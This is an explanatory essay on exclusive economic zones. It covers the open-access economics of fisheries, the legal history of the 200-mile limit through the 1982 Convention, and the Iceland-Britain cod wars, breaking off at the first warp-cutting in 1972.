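# Exclusive Economic Zones and the Enclosure of Ocean Fisheries

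## Open-access fishing and what a property line can change

An exclusive economic zone (EEZ) is a belt of sea, reaching up to 200 nautical miles (about 370 kilometres) from a country's coast, in which that country alone decides who may fish. Other countries' ships may still sail through it. Until 1945 most of this water was open to any country's fishing boats, but by 1982 coastal states had turned it into national fishing zones. According to Barrett's *Property Rights to the World’s (Linear) Ocean Fisheries in Customary International Law* (2024), the zones cover about 40% of the ocean and supply about 97% of the world's commercial catch.

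The territorial sea is the strip nearest the shore, at most 12 miles wide, and the coastal state has sovereignty over it. The high seas lie beyond every country's zone, and all states may fish there, subject to their treaty duties.

The usual economic argument for property lines at sea is that people collectively overfish when anyone may fish. The argument is good, but it depends on assumptions about where fish live and how governments manage them, and those assumptions hold only in some seas.

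### Why boats keep coming

In the summer of 1951 a young Canadian economist, H. Scott Gordon, surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island for the government. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) traces the work through Gordon's papers. Lobster landings had not risen in years, although the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially. There were too many fishermen, and they were poor. Gordon wanted to know why nobody left and more kept arriving.

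Open access eliminates a fishery's resource rent, which is the value of the catch minus the full cost of taking it. Full cost includes what the crew and the money in the boat could have earned elsewhere, so a fishery with no rent still pays people a living of sorts. On land, an owner collects the rent and stops hiring when the next worker would add less to the value of the harvest than the wage. An open-access fishery has no owner to limit entry, so fishermen join whenever the average boat earns more than it costs. Part of each newcomer's catch would otherwise have gone to other boats, but the newcomer does not bear that loss. Boats therefore keep entering until the average boat only just covers its costs, and by then the rent is gone. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, even argued that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation in fisheries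 is a symptom of this missing rent.

Nor does it help a fisherman to hold back. "The fish in the sea are valueless to the fisherman", Gordon wrote, because nobody can be sure that fish left today will be there tomorrow. (NOAA's *Sole Ownership of Living Marine Resources* (1993), a study from the US ocean agency, reprints the passage.)

Economists now call a fishery like this "open access" because anyone may enter and no one limits total fishing. Gordon called it "common property". Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop later objected that groups have held resources in common since prehistory and often managed them well, so common ownership is not the same as open access. Gordon's argument became famous in 1968 as Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons". Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that Gordon and another Canadian economist, Anthony Scott, usually get the credit for stating the theory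 first, and that Hardin mentions neither.

### The Gordon-Schaefer model

The textbook version of the theory is named after both Gordon and Milner Schaefer, an American biologist who put a proper growth curve into the model in 1957. In Gordon's equations, the fish population falls in a straight line as the catch rises, so more fishing always brings in at least a little more fish. With Schaefer's curve, fishing harder eventually brings in less.

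Call the weight of the stock (the fish population) *x*, and its weight when nobody fishes *K*. Each year the stock grows by

*rx*(1 − *x/K*),

where *r* is the growth rate of a small population with plenty of room. Growth is nil when there are no fish, nil again when the sea is full, and greatest halfway between. Boats catch *qEx*, where *E* is fishing effort (boat-days, say) and *q* is the share of the stock that one unit of effort takes. If the catch equals the growth, the stock holds steady, at *x* = *K*(1 − *qE/r*). Fish sell at price *p*, a unit of effort costs *c*, and the rent is therefore *pqEx* − *cE*. Lindroos, in *One-player game*, works through the algebra in a set of lecture slides.

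Most of the economics then depends on one ratio, *c*/(*pqK*), which is the cost of a unit of effort divided by what that unit would earn in an unfished sea. If the ratio is 0.2, fishing is profitable whenever the stock is above 20% of its unfished level. Under open access, boats enter until the stock falls to that 20%, and they stop there only because fishing it down further would lose money.

A sole owner would stop much sooner, at exactly half the open-access effort. That level gives the largest rent and leaves the stock at 60% of the unfished level. Each unit of effort then brings in three times its cost, so an outsider has a reason to send more boats. But one more unit would raise the value of the total catch by only *c*, its own cost, because the rest of what it lands would have gone to boats already fishing. A newcomer would enter anyway because that loss falls on other people's boats,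 while a sole owner would bear the loss and so adds no more effort.

Between one owner and unlimited entry there are the cases that matter most for countries, in which a handful of deciders fish the same stock and each picks its own effort, taking the others' as given. A country with half the fleet counts half the damage an extra boat does; a country with a tenth counts a tenth. With *n* identical deciders the stock settles at

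*x/K* = (1 + 0.2*n*)/(*n* + 1),

and total rent, as a share of what a sole owner would earn, is 4*n*/(*n* + 1)².

| Independent deciders | Stock left, % of unfished | Total effort, sole owner = 100 | Total catch, sole owner = 100 | Total rent, sole owner = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 47 | 133 | 104 | 89 |
| 5 | 33 | 167 | 93 | 56 |
| 10 | 27 | 182 | 83 | 33 |
| Open access | 20 | 200 | 67 | 0 |

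The rent column agrees with *Cooperative and coalition games*, a lecture on fishing treaties, which gives losses of 11.1% for two countries, 44.4% for five and 66.9% for ten. The catch column shows that two countries land slightly more fish than a sole owner would, but earn less from it. Five countries land only 7% less than a sole owner, but lose nearly half the rent. Landings alone are therefore a poor guide to how a fishery is doing, at least until it is doing very badly.

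The example probably understates what countries lose by competing, because it assumes that each picks one permanent level of effort and looks only at the long-run result. In a 1980 analysis that FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, summarises, the mathematician Colin Clark argued that even two identical countries can end up close to the open-access outcome. Estimates from real fisheries vary. A case study that FAO cites looked at the hake shared by Angola, Namibia and South Africa and put the loss from poor cooperation at roughly 25% of the potential rent, which would fall between the rows for two and five deciders.

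### Why they do not simply agree

Every country in the table except the sole owner could do better by agreement, but each could also gain by breaking the agreement. Suppose two countries agree to hold total effort at the sole owner's level and split the rent, 50% each. If one keeps the agreement and the other fishes as hard as suits it, the cheat gets 56% and the honest partner 38%. If both fish as they like, each gets 44%. FAO describes the general situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than cooperating would.

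Two countries can often cooperate, because each can see that cheating will end the bargain and leave it with 44% of the rent instead of 50%. Cooperation is harder with three, because each gets only a third of the rent under a full agreement. If one leaves and the other two keep acting together, the fishery has two decision-makers and the country that left gets 44%, so the threat of ending the full agreement no longer deters it.

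Differences between countries make agreement somewhat easier, since a country with high costs may accept payment to fish less. *Cooperative and coalition games* reports 50,000 simulations for each number of countries, with costs drawn at random. Some division of the gains could keep every member in a full agreement in 78% of the runs with three countries, 10% with five, and almost none with nine or ten. Pintassilgo, Finus and colleagues (2008), in *Stability and Success of Regional Fisheries Management Organizations*, conclude that the more states compete for a stock, the more they would gain from full cooperation, but the less likely a large agreement is to last.

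Seen this way, a national zone is a substitute for an agreement. It tries to bring *n* down by law.

### Two races

The race described so far takes place over years. A boat or a country fishes harder now because others may take whatever it leaves, and the stock shrinks. Governments have long had a direct remedy. They can set a total allowable catch (TAC), a limit on what all boats together may take from a stock in a year or season, and close the fishery when the boats reach it.

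Suppose a government sets the TAC at the sole owner's catch in the example, enforces it perfectly, and lets boats take the fish first come, first served. The stock stays at 60%, and competition between boats no longer depletes it. But two-thirds of the value of the catch is rent, which goes to whoever catches the fish before the closure. Each boat owner therefore gains by buying a bigger engine, then a bigger hold, and then replacing both once the neighbours have caught up. Spending on the fleet can triple before the rent runs out, without increasing the total catch.

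In *Moving through the Narrows*, a history of fishing rights and regulation from Magna Carta to modern quotas, Scott distinguishes two effects of expanded fishing: it reduced the stocks, and it raised costs as vessels raced each other to find fish, catch them and get them to port. Closures gave the stocks some protection until new boats overwhelmed the effect, but they made the cost problem worse. Owners treated each closure rule as a challenge and raced at every opening. Seasons grew shorter, which gave owners a reason to invest in still more speed. Limiting the number of licences did not solve the problem, because the remaining boats still had to compete for the same total catch.

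A government can therefore end the depletion of a stock without ending the rush to fish within the season, which is why some countries later divided the total catch into individual quotas. Conversely, a country can divide its catch among its boats in an orderly way while a neighbour depletes the stock they share.

### What has to be true of the zone

A 200-mile line gives the sole owner's result only if the whole stock lives inside it, the coastal state keeps outsiders out, and the state limits its own boats. If any of these conditions fails, some of the competition survives. It may move to the edge of the zone or into a neighbour's waters, or it may continue at home among boats under one flag. The sole-owner model also covers only a single stock, so it doesn't show where the excluded boats go next. Their owners will look for other fishing grounds, perhaps off the coast of a state that is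 too poor to keep them away or glad to collect a fee for access.

Where the fish live is a matter of biology, and the line cannot alter it. Stocks fall into a few kinds.

| Kind of stock | Where it lives | Example | Who may catch what one coastal state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one zone | Almost wholly in one state's EEZ | Icelandic cod | That state's own boats |
| Shared | In the zones of two or more states | Hake off Namibia and South Africa | The neighbours' boats as well |
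| Straddling | In a zone and in the high seas next to it | Bering Sea pollock | Any state's boats, just past the line |
| Highly migratory | Across many zones and the high seas | Skipjack tuna | Boats in all those zones and on the high seas |
| High seas only | Outside every zone | Orange roughy on some remote seamounts | Any state's boats |

A stock that crosses a border may cause no trouble if the fish on one side have little effect on the fish on the other. In the 1980s Canada and the United States both fished scallops on Georges Bank, off New England. FAO cites this as a case where managing separately was perfectly acceptable, because the American catch hardly affected Canada's earnings. Pacific salmon are at the other extreme, because each country's boats cannot avoid catching some fish from the other's rivers.

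Economists disagree about whether dividing the sea is an improvement for fish that roam the whole ocean. Barrett models fleets setting out from ports around a circular sea. He finds that enclosure is efficient for fish that stay near the shore, but that open seas yield more in total than full enclosure for highly migratory fish. Boats cost money even when they sit in port, so it is cheaper to let a few range widely than to make every country build enough to fish its own waters. Banzhaf (2026), in *Are Open Access Fisheries Really Preferable?*, replies that this result depends on assuming each boat can pass over a given stretch of water only once. If boats can go back over their own waters, open and enclosed seas do equally well. If boats fishing the same spot also get in each other's way, as is realistic, full enclosure does better.

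Banzhaf's argument seems stronger, at least where enforcement costs nothing. But a point common to both models is more useful for judging real zones. If fish spread out instantly across the whole sea, each country's catch reduces the stock for all the others, with or without boundaries. Ten countries that each control a tenth of the ocean still decide separately how much to catch. In Banzhaf's version, enclosure stops boats from crowding one another, but each country, by assumption, still ignores the effect of its catch on the common stock.

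Keeping outsiders out costs money. Banzhaf notes that open access can be better when watching and guarding a resource would cost more than the rent it protects, and gives the open range of the American West before barbed wire as a possible example. A 200-mile zone is a lot of water to patrol. An outsider whom the coastal state cannot stop counts as one more decider in the table, regardless of the law. The gap between the first two rows gives an idea of what one such outsider might cost.

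The effect of sole ownership also depends on whether the owner plans ahead. The owner need not be a private company. NOAA, following Scott, counts a cooperative, a government board or an international authority as a sole owner if it has exclusive rights to a complete, self-sustaining stock. Gordon Munro, a fisheries economist and former student of Scott's, explains in *Tribute to Anthony Scott on the Fiftieth Anniversary* (2005) that Scott showed in 1955 that, on H. Scott Gordon's assumptions, an owner who cares only about the current season will fish exactly as an open-access fleet does. The owner will fish differently only if it treats the fish left in the water as capital, an investment in later catches. A government facing an election, or a fishing port with boats to pay off, may well not do this.

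A government can also take exclusive control of a fishery and then let all its own citizens fish there. Only one country is involved, but there are as many deciders as boats, so the fishery is back near the bottom row of the first table. NOAA describes something close to this in the United States after 1977, when American boats, many of them better equipped, replaced the foreign fleets. By the mid-1980s they were overfishing half of the stocks or groups of stocks under federal management plans, and haddock and cod in the Northwest Atlantic had not recovered.

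## How the 200-mile zone became law, 1945 to 1982

For more than three centuries before 1945, most governments held that a country controlled a narrow strip of water along its coast and that the sea beyond was open to everyone. The Dutch lawyer Hugo Grotius argued for free seas in *Mare Liberum* in 1609, when Portugal and Spain claimed whole oceans. By the end of the eighteenth century, the strip was usually three miles wide, roughly the reach of a cannon on the shore. Unrestricted fishing seemed harmless while people believed the fish could not run out. The biologist Thomas Huxley said at an exhibition in London in 1883 that probably all the great sea fisheries were inexhaustible, and that nothing people did seriously affected the number of fish.

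Governments that tried to extend their rights further offshore failed. After buying Alaska, the United States seized British vessels in the Bering Sea to protect the fur seals that bred on American islands. In 1893 arbitrators ruled that it had no property right in the seals beyond three miles. According to Sun (2025), in *Origins and Evolution of the Exclusive Economic Zone*, one arbitrator explained that they had found no precedent for such a right and did not feel entitled to create one. In 1930 a League of Nations conference failed to agree even on the width of the territorial sea, and only the delegations from Portugal, Belgium, Iceland and Denmark wanted coastal states to have fishing rights beyond it.

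### Truman's offer

On 28 September 1945 President Harry Truman issued two proclamations. In one, he claimed the oil, gas and minerals of the American continental shelf, the shallow seabed that slopes away from the coast. According to a United Nations history, this claim was partly a response to pressure from oil companies. In the other, *Proclamation 2668* (Truman, 1945), he declared that the United States could properly set up conservation zones for fisheries in the high seas off its coasts. The United States would make the rules alone where only Americans had fished, and by agreement with foreign governments where their citizens had fished too. Any other state could do the same off its own shores, provided it recognised any American fishing interests there.

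No treaty gave Truman this right. Much of the law of the sea was customary international law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. A government that wants to change such a rule has to claim more than the rule allows. The rule changes if enough other states make the same claim, but stands if they reject it. Truman needed other states to accept his claim, so his concession to them was a practical necessity as well as a courtesy.

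The claim was modest, and the accompanying press release denied any extension of American territorial waters (Selak 1950). American officials consulted twelve governments beforehand, and Britain accepted the fisheries policy reluctantly. The United States had reason to be careful, since its own boats fished off other countries' coasts. In *United States Policy with Regard to High Seas Fisheries*, Chapman (1948) described the government's aim as getting the most food possible from the sea, year after year, which is a different aim from keeping foreigners out. The United States never used the proclamation to claim a particular zone.

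### A misread map

Chile went much further. On 23 June 1947 President Gabriel González Videla proclaimed sovereignty over the sea off Chile, with a protection zone for whaling and fishing that reached 200 miles. Peru made a similar claim on 1 August. Both countries left navigation free.

The idea of a 200-mile zone started with a Chilean whaling company that wanted to keep foreign fleets from returning after the war. The company would have been content with 50 miles, but its lawyer wanted a precedent, and the one the company chose was unrelated to fishing. Armanet, who later traced the business interests behind the claim, found a similar motive in Ecuador, where firms wanted to restrict American competition for tuna.

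In October 1939 the foreign ministers of the American republics signed the Declaration of Panama, which was meant to keep the fighting of the Second World War out of a belt of sea around the Americas. The *Counter-Memorial of the Government of Chile* (2010), a filing at the International Court of Justice, lists the declaration as an act of the republics, though some accounts credit it to Britain and the United States. In Barrett's retelling, the US State Department had prepared a map with a line 300 miles out. President Franklin Roosevelt marked 11 points along the outer edge in pencil and joined them with a ruler, which made the belt between 300 and 500 miles wide. The final declaration gave the points only as coordinates.

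The whaling company relied on a map in a Chilean magazine instead of plotting the belt's limits itself. The map wrongly showed the belt as about 200 miles wide off Chile, and the president adopted the figure without checking it. The 200-mile limit that now applies to fishing around most of the world's coasts therefore has no basis in biology, economics or precedent.

A claim based on distance from shore suited Chile and Peru because their seabed drops steeply near the coast. A claim to the continental shelf, like Truman's, would have given them very little.

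Britain protested to Chile in February 1948, in a note that Chile later filed at the International Court of Justice (2010). Chile still joined Ecuador and Peru in issuing the *Declaracion sobre Zona Maritima* (1952), known as the Santiago Declaration, on 18 August 1952. Each country claimed exclusive sovereignty and jurisdiction out to at least 200 miles. They argued that the old territorial sea was too narrow for conserving and using the fish to which coastal countries were entitled. They promised foreign ships only innocent passage, the right to sail through without harming the coastal state, whereas Chile and Peru had promised full freedom of navigation in 1947.

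### One vote short

The United Nations held a conference in Geneva in 1958 to write down the law of the sea. It produced four treaties but no agreement on the width of the territorial sea, or on whether a coastal state could keep foreign fishing boats out of the water beyond it.

The delegates gave coastal states stronger rights over offshore oil than over fish. They agreed that each coastal state had "sovereign rights" to the resources of its continental shelf, while the water above remained high seas. For fish, they recognized only a "special interest" in the stocks nearby. A coastal state could impose conservation rules there on its own, but it had to consult first, show an urgent need and scientific support, and treat foreign boats the same as its own.

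A second conference met in 1960 to settle the width of the territorial sea. The United States and Canada proposed six miles, plus a fishing zone of six more. The plan fell one vote short of the required two-thirds majority. If it had passed, exclusive fishing might have been limited to 12 miles for a long time.

States then set their own limits. Twelve European countries agreed in 1964 that each would have exclusive fishing rights within six miles of its coast and share the next six miles with countries whose boats habitually fished there. The United States declared a 12-mile fishing zone in 1966. By 1970, nine Latin American countries had adopted a 200-mile limit: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador, El Salvador, Nicaragua, Panama, Peru and Uruguay.

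### Kenya's compromise

In the 1960s, owners of distant-water fleets (vessels that fish far from home) built powerful ships with better nets, some of which could also process the catch on board. The European empires broke up in the same decade. UN membership tripled between 1945 and 1978, mainly because of decolonisation, and the new governments had played no part in making the old rules. Many wanted what they called a New International Economic Order, in which poorer countries would control their own natural resources, including the fish off their coasts, and get a larger share of the world's income.

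In *The Exclusive Economic Zone*, Nandan, a Fijian diplomat who chaired some of the negotiations, describes what followed. In 1971 Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador and Peru sent observers to a meeting of the Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee, through which Asian and African governments discussed international law. Most delegations there supported some kind of economic zone beyond a 12-mile territorial sea. At the committee's next meeting, in January 1972, Kenya presented a paper on "The Exclusive Economic Zone Concept". Later that year Kenya submitted draft articles to the UN committee preparing a third conference.

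Kenya complained that freedom of the high seas benefited only developed countries, which had the ships to fish wherever they liked, while many poorer states could not yet fish their own coastal waters. Some of those poorer states had responded by claiming territorial seas of 200 miles, which alarmed the naval and shipping powers because they feared losing their right of passage.

Under the Kenyan draft, a coastal state would control the fish and minerals up to 200 miles out, and everyone else would keep the freedom to sail, fly over and lay cables. Caribbean countries had proposed nearly the same division that June, under the name "patrimonial sea".

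The big fishing nations mostly tried to limit the coastal state's powers rather than oppose the zone outright. The Soviet Union and Japan wanted coastal states to have only a preferential right, meaning a first claim to the fish. The Soviet delegation argued that fish a developing country could not catch would die unused unless others took them, which would be an unjustifiable waste of food. The United States wanted separate rules for different kinds of fish, with international management of tuna. The final treaty kept much of this as duties on the coastal state.

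### The wave of claims

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea opened in December 1973. By the following summer, more than 100 countries had proposed some form of economic zone. In April 1975 Nandan, chairing a working group, told delegates that the coastal state's rights to the zone's resources were no longer controversial. The draft issued that spring had almost the same wording on the zone as the final treaty.

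The conference then continued for years over other issues. Delegates had agreed to adopt everything together or nothing, so a country could accept a loss on fishing in return for a gain elsewhere, such as guaranteed passage through straits. Governments with fish to protect claimed 200-mile zones before the other issues were settled.

The United States had interests on both sides. The witness list for *Extending Jurisdiction of the United States Over Certain Ocean Areas* (1974), a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee, includes New England fishermen and boat owners, who had foreign fleets off their coast, and the American Tunaboat Association, whose members fished off other countries' coasts. In 1976 the United States claimed a 200-mile fisheries conservation zone. Britain, which had just opposed Iceland's 200-mile limit, claimed its own zone in 1977. By 1979 about ten times as many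 countries claimed 200 miles as in 1972.

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) came afterwards. It opened for signature in Jamaica on 10 December 1982 and entered into force in November 1994. It has 172 parties, by the United Nations' count. The United States is not a party but has claimed a full exclusive economic zone since 1983 under customary law. An earlier version of Barrett's paper counts 149 UN members with a coast, of which 113 claim a 200-mile zone, 15 have a narrower one because neighbours are too close, and 21 have none.

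### What a coastal state gets and owes

Article 56 gives the coastal state sovereign rights to explore, exploit, conserve and manage the natural resources of the zone. Negotiators took the phrase "sovereign rights" from the continental shelf treaty of 1958. These rights cover the fish but not the water itself. Article 57 caps the zone at 200 miles from the baseline, normally the low-water line along the coast. The territorial sea takes up to 12 of those miles, leaving a belt at least 188 miles wide where no neighbouring state's claim overlaps. Under Article 73 the coastal state may board, inspect and arrest foreign boats that break its fishing laws.

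The coastal state's duties begin with Article 61, which requires it to set an allowable catch and make sure that overfishing does not endanger its stocks. It must aim to keep or restore them at levels that can produce the maximum sustainable yield (the largest catch that a stock can support year after year), "as qualified by relevant environmental and economic factors". In the Gordon-Schaefer example, that level is half the unfished stock, whereas a sole owner would keep 60%. The qualifying words allow a state to choose the owner's level, but they also allow a government to let the stock fall below the maximum-yield level to protect jobs this year.

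Article 62 deals with the Soviet complaint about waste. The coastal state must work out how much its own boats can catch and give other states access to the rest of the allowable catch. If a government sets the allowable catch at 100,000 tonnes and estimates that its fleet can take 60,000, it must offer foreigners the remaining 40,000, on conditions that it sets itself. But it could leave no surplus by setting the limit at 60,000 tonnes or announcing that its fleet can take 100,000, and a foreign government that doubts the figures has little recourse.

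Under the Convention, fishing disputes generally go to binding settlement, but Article 297(3) lets a coastal state refuse it in disputes over its rights to the fish in its zone. The exemption covers the allowable catch, the state's estimate of its own fishing capacity, the sharing of any surplus and the terms of its conservation laws. In some cases another state can require the coastal state to go through conciliation, but the conciliation commission's report is not binding, and the commission may not substitute its own judgement for the coastal state's.

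| Article | What the coastal state must do | What another state can do about a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | Respect freedom of navigation | Seek a binding decision |
| 61 | Limit catches and protect stocks from serious danger | Require conciliation, if the failure is manifest |
| 62 | Determine its catch limit and capacity, and offer any surplus | Require conciliation, if the state arbitrarily refuses to set the figures or to allocate a surplus it has declared |
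| 63 and 64 | Seek agreement, or cooperate, with others fishing the same stock | Press for talks, with no set limits to fall back on if they fail |
| 73 | Release arrested boats and crews promptly once someone posts a reasonable bond | Ask a court or tribunal to order their release |

A coastal state can be taken to court for detaining a foreign trawler too long, but not for letting its own trawlers deplete its cod stocks.

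Articles 63 and 64 cover fish stocks that extend beyond a single zone. For a shared stock, the states concerned must "seek" to agree on how to conserve it. For a straddling stock, the coastal state must seek agreement with every country fishing the stock outside its zone, but only on measures for the waters outside. For tuna and other highly migratory fish, the coastal state and the fishing states must cooperate directly or through an international organisation. Neither article specifies how to divide the catch. Unless the countries reach an agreement, each makes its own fishing decisions, as in the open-access model.

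The Convention therefore gives a coastal state strong rights to keep outsiders out of its zone but only weakly limits what the state itself does there. Coastal states wanted this arrangement, and they probably would not have accepted a quota set by a foreign tribunal for their own fishermen.

### An unequal division

The uniform width gave the most water to countries with long coastlines and scattered islands, so the United States and France gained a great deal from a rule that developing countries had largely drafted. Landlocked countries got no zone.

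Landlocked states had expected to lose out. When Latin American governments met in Lima in 1970 to endorse wide coastal claims, Bolivia and Paraguay voted against. In 1973 African governments declared that landlocked neighbours should share the fish on the same basis as the coastal state's own citizens. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea offered less. Under Articles 69 and 70, landlocked and geographically disadvantaged states may take part in fishing "an appropriate part of the surplus", on terms they must work out with the coastal state. If the coastal state declares no surplus, they have no share to claim.

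Some critics objected to the national zones altogether. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, had called for the seabed beyond national limits to be the common heritage of mankind. The Convention applies that principle to the minerals of the deep seabed. Nearly all the fish worth catching live closer to shore, and they went to the nearest country. Pardo thought the zones divided among nations what should have been held for everyone. FAO's *Marine fisheries and the law of the sea* (1993) found a decade later that a few coastal states had made large gains and a few distant-water nations had suffered large losses.

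Kenya would have answered that the old system was also unequal, because a free sea belonged in practice to the countries that could afford the ships. That is a fair reply for Kenya, but it doesn't help Bolivia, which has no coast and so could not claim a zone of its own.

### Barrett's explanation

Barrett has an economic theory of why the rule changed when it did. His model uses the same circular ocean as his comparison of open and enclosed seas, but adds two steps at the start. First, each country claims a zone of whatever width it likes. Second, if countries generally claim the same width, that width becomes law for everyone; otherwise the old rule stands. Countries then decide how many boats to send and how far.

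Without the middle step, each country picks the width that suits it and takes the others' zones as given. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which no country can gain by changing its zone alone. For fish that roam the whole ocean, this leads to complete enclosure, because a country that widens its zone pushes other fleets out of its waters and expects to lose no access to theirs.

If a country can claim a wider zone only by accepting that every other country may do the same, the claim also shuts its own boats out of other countries' waters. The same number of countries still fish the same stock, but at higher cost. Each country therefore prefers free seas, and Barrett concludes that custom is why governments did not enclose the whole ocean long ago.

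With fish that stay near one shore the two versions agree. When foreign boats come, there is too much fishing and too much sailing, and a zone cures both by leaving each coastal state as sole owner of its own stock. Narrow zones make little difference at first. The foreigners leave only when the part of the stock outside the line is too small to pay for the voyage. Let the fish extend a distance *s* from shore, let *l* be the distance from each port to the middle of the ocean, and let *g* be the extra cost per unit of effort for each mile a boat travels out, return trip included. The other letters are those of the Gordon-Schaefer model. The width that drives the foreigners out is then

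*s*[*pqK* − *c* − *g*(4*l* − *s*)] / (*pqK* + *c* − *gs*).

Suppose the fish extend 200 miles from shore and foreign ports are 1,000 miles away. A unit of fishing effort costs 20 in port, plus 20 for each 1,000 miles from port. If that unit would earn 50 in an unfished sea, foreign boats stay at home and nobody needs a zone. If better gear raises the earnings to 100, foreign boats come, and a zone of about 76 miles is enough to send them away. If the earnings reach 200, the zone must be about 133 miles. Because any wider zone works just as well, Barrett treats foreign entry as the trigger and the exact figure as arbitrary. Governments needed a figure that was large enough and already familiar, and Chile had already claimed 200 miles.

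Much of the history fits this explanation. Chile, Peru and Ecuador acted when foreign whalers and tuna boats threatened their industries, and the general rush to claim zones followed the arrival of new fleets in the 1960s. The Mediterranean supports the point about reciprocity. France and Spain claimed zones in the Atlantic in the 1970s but waited until 2012 and 2013 to do so in the Mediterranean, because similar claims by their neighbours would have confined each country's boats to its own waters. Barrett also cites Canada, which has kept to 200 miles even where the Grand Banks extend farther.

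The theory explains the timing less well. Foreign fleets worried Chile in 1947, but the 200-mile zone did not become law for almost thirty years. Barrett suggests that the growing number of coastal states also pushed countries towards wider zones. This would follow if having more states only shortened the voyages between them, but in the model it also divides the same ocean and fish among more owners, which reduces the necessary width under the formula above. Decolonisation probably mattered more at the middle step, where a claim needs supporters. The Latin American states had few supporters in 1960, but most of Africa supported them a decade later.

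Barrett contrasts his account with that of Verdier and Voeten, who argue that customary law reaches a tipping point because states want different things. The order of events seems roughly to fit their argument. The states with the most to gain moved first, newly independent states joined them, and Britain accepted the zone only when it was losing anyway.

The law moved from three miles to 200 in stages, not in the single jump Barrett describes. The number of 12-mile claims grew steadily until 1972. In 1974 the International Court of Justice, ruling on cases that Britain and West Germany had brought against Iceland, found that a 12-mile fishing zone was already customary law, as Sun notes. It also recognised a preferential right for countries that depend heavily on coastal fishing, but declined to rule on whether a 50-mile zone was valid in general. In the formula, too, the width needed grows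 gradually from zero as foreign boats improve. Iceland's limit grew in much the same way, to four miles in 1952, 12 in 1958, 50 in 1972 and 200 in 1975.

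## The cod wars between Iceland and Britain

Iceland had no navy and relied on a coast guard with a handful of patrol ships. British boats had fished Icelandic waters since the early fifteenth century, and the Royal Navy began protecting them in 1958. The last British trawlers nevertheless left on 1 December 1976.

Historians count these disputes differently. *The Cod and the Cold War* (Guðmundsson, 2006) describes four, one for each new limit. Many historians count three, because Britain sent no warships in the 1950s dispute over the four-mile limit. The Icelandic historian Björn Þorsteinsson called his book *Ten Cod Wars* and began his account in 1415.

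| Iceland's new limit | Britain's answer | Settlement | What Britain kept inside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 miles, 1952 | Ban on landing Icelandic fish | End of the ban, 1956 | Nothing |
| 12 miles, 1958 | Naval escorts | Exchange of notes, March 1961 | Seasonal fishing in parts of the outer six miles for three years, with no catch limit |
| 50 miles, 1972 | Court case, tugs, then naval escorts | Interim agreement, November 1973 | Two years' fishing by up to 139 trawlers, with an expected catch of about 130,000 tonnes a year |
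| 200 miles, 1975 | Tugs, then naval escorts | Oslo agreement, June 1976 | Six months' fishing by an average of 24 trawlers at a time |

### The landing ban

In 1901 Denmark, which then ruled Iceland, agreed with Britain on a three-mile fishing limit around the island. Iceland became fully independent in 1944. It relied on fish for its exports and feared that the foreign trawlers returning after the war would deplete the stocks. It ended the treaty, and by 1952 it had a four-mile limit.

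Iceland's new baselines mattered more than the extra mile. In 1951 the International Court of Justice had accepted Norway's straight baselines across the mouths of its fjords, and Iceland now drew similar lines across its own bays. Its fishing zone grew from 25,000 to 43,000 square kilometres, according to Steinsson's 2016 review of research on the cod wars.

The British government protested, but after the Norwegian ruling it had little legal basis for its objection. The trawling industry stopped Icelandic boats from landing fresh fish in British ports. The historian Guðni Th. Jóhannesson found in *Did he matter?* that officials privately thought the ban probably broke Britain's treaty obligations and its own law on criminal conspiracy. They let it continue, hoping Iceland would give way. One Foreign Office official wanted to "prevent the infection spreading to the Faroes and Greenland".

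The ban hurt Iceland at first. But in 1953 Iceland, a founding member of NATO, signed a large agreement to trade fish for Soviet oil, and the Soviet Union soon became one of its main customers. The United States also bought more frozen fillets. British trawler owners wanted a promise that Iceland would not extend its fishing limit again, but they lifted the ban without one in November 1956, after talks under the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation. In 1955, officials in London had concluded that British trawlers should have naval protection if Iceland tried to extend its limit again.

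### Frigates and fishing boxes

Iceland waited for the 1958 conference on the law of the sea. When the delegates failed to agree on a width, it announced a 12-mile fishing limit from 1 September. It had offered to let British trawlers fish inside the line for three more years in return for moving some baselines further out. Britain refused the offer and sent frigates.

British trawlers fished in boxes that warships guarded. An Icelandic patrol ship could hardly arrest a trawler with a frigate alongside, but the trawler had to stay in the box even when the fish were elsewhere. Steinsson notes that this reduced the catch and that neither the industry nor the government could sustain this arrangement for long. Rough seas also damaged the ships. By February 1960, 53 British warships had taken part.

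The Navy withdrew shortly before the 1960 conference, and a year later Britain accepted something close to Iceland's 1958 offer. In the *Exchange of notes constituting an agreement settling the fisheries dispute* (1961), Britain said that it would "no longer object" to a 12-mile zone, and Iceland moved its baselines outward in four places. For three years, British boats could fish between six and 12 miles out in seven areas, each with its own season. Other parts of that belt stayed closed to them all year. The notes include no tonnage limits.

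In the settlement, Iceland said it would keep working for wider limits but would give Britain six months' notice of any extension, and either country could then take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. This is weaker than the assurance Guðmundsson describes, that Iceland would not extend its limit unilaterally again. The Icelandic opposition said that the government had signed under duress and that an opposition government would not honour the clause.

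### The wire cutter

Iceland's opposition won the 1971 election on a promise to extend the country's fishing limit to 50 miles. It chose that distance because the best fishing grounds lay within it and 200 miles would have been much harder to patrol. On 31 August 1971, the new government told Britain that the clause referring disputes to the International Court of Justice had served its purpose and no longer applied, as Iceland later told the United Nations General Assembly.

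Britain and West Germany went to the Court anyway. In August 1972, two weeks before the new limit took effect, the judges issued an interim order that let British boats take up to 170,000 tonnes of fish a year from the area. Iceland ignored the order and refused to appear before the Court.

The Coast Guard now had a more effective tool than arrest, a cutter that could sever the two steel cables, called warps, that pull a trawler's net. A patrol ship crossed behind the trawler, dragging the cutter on a long line. If the cutter severed a warp, the crew could lose the net and everything in it. The head of the Coast Guard had designed the device during the 12-mile dispute, but talks began before he could use it. A patrol ship first cut a warp on 5 September 1972.

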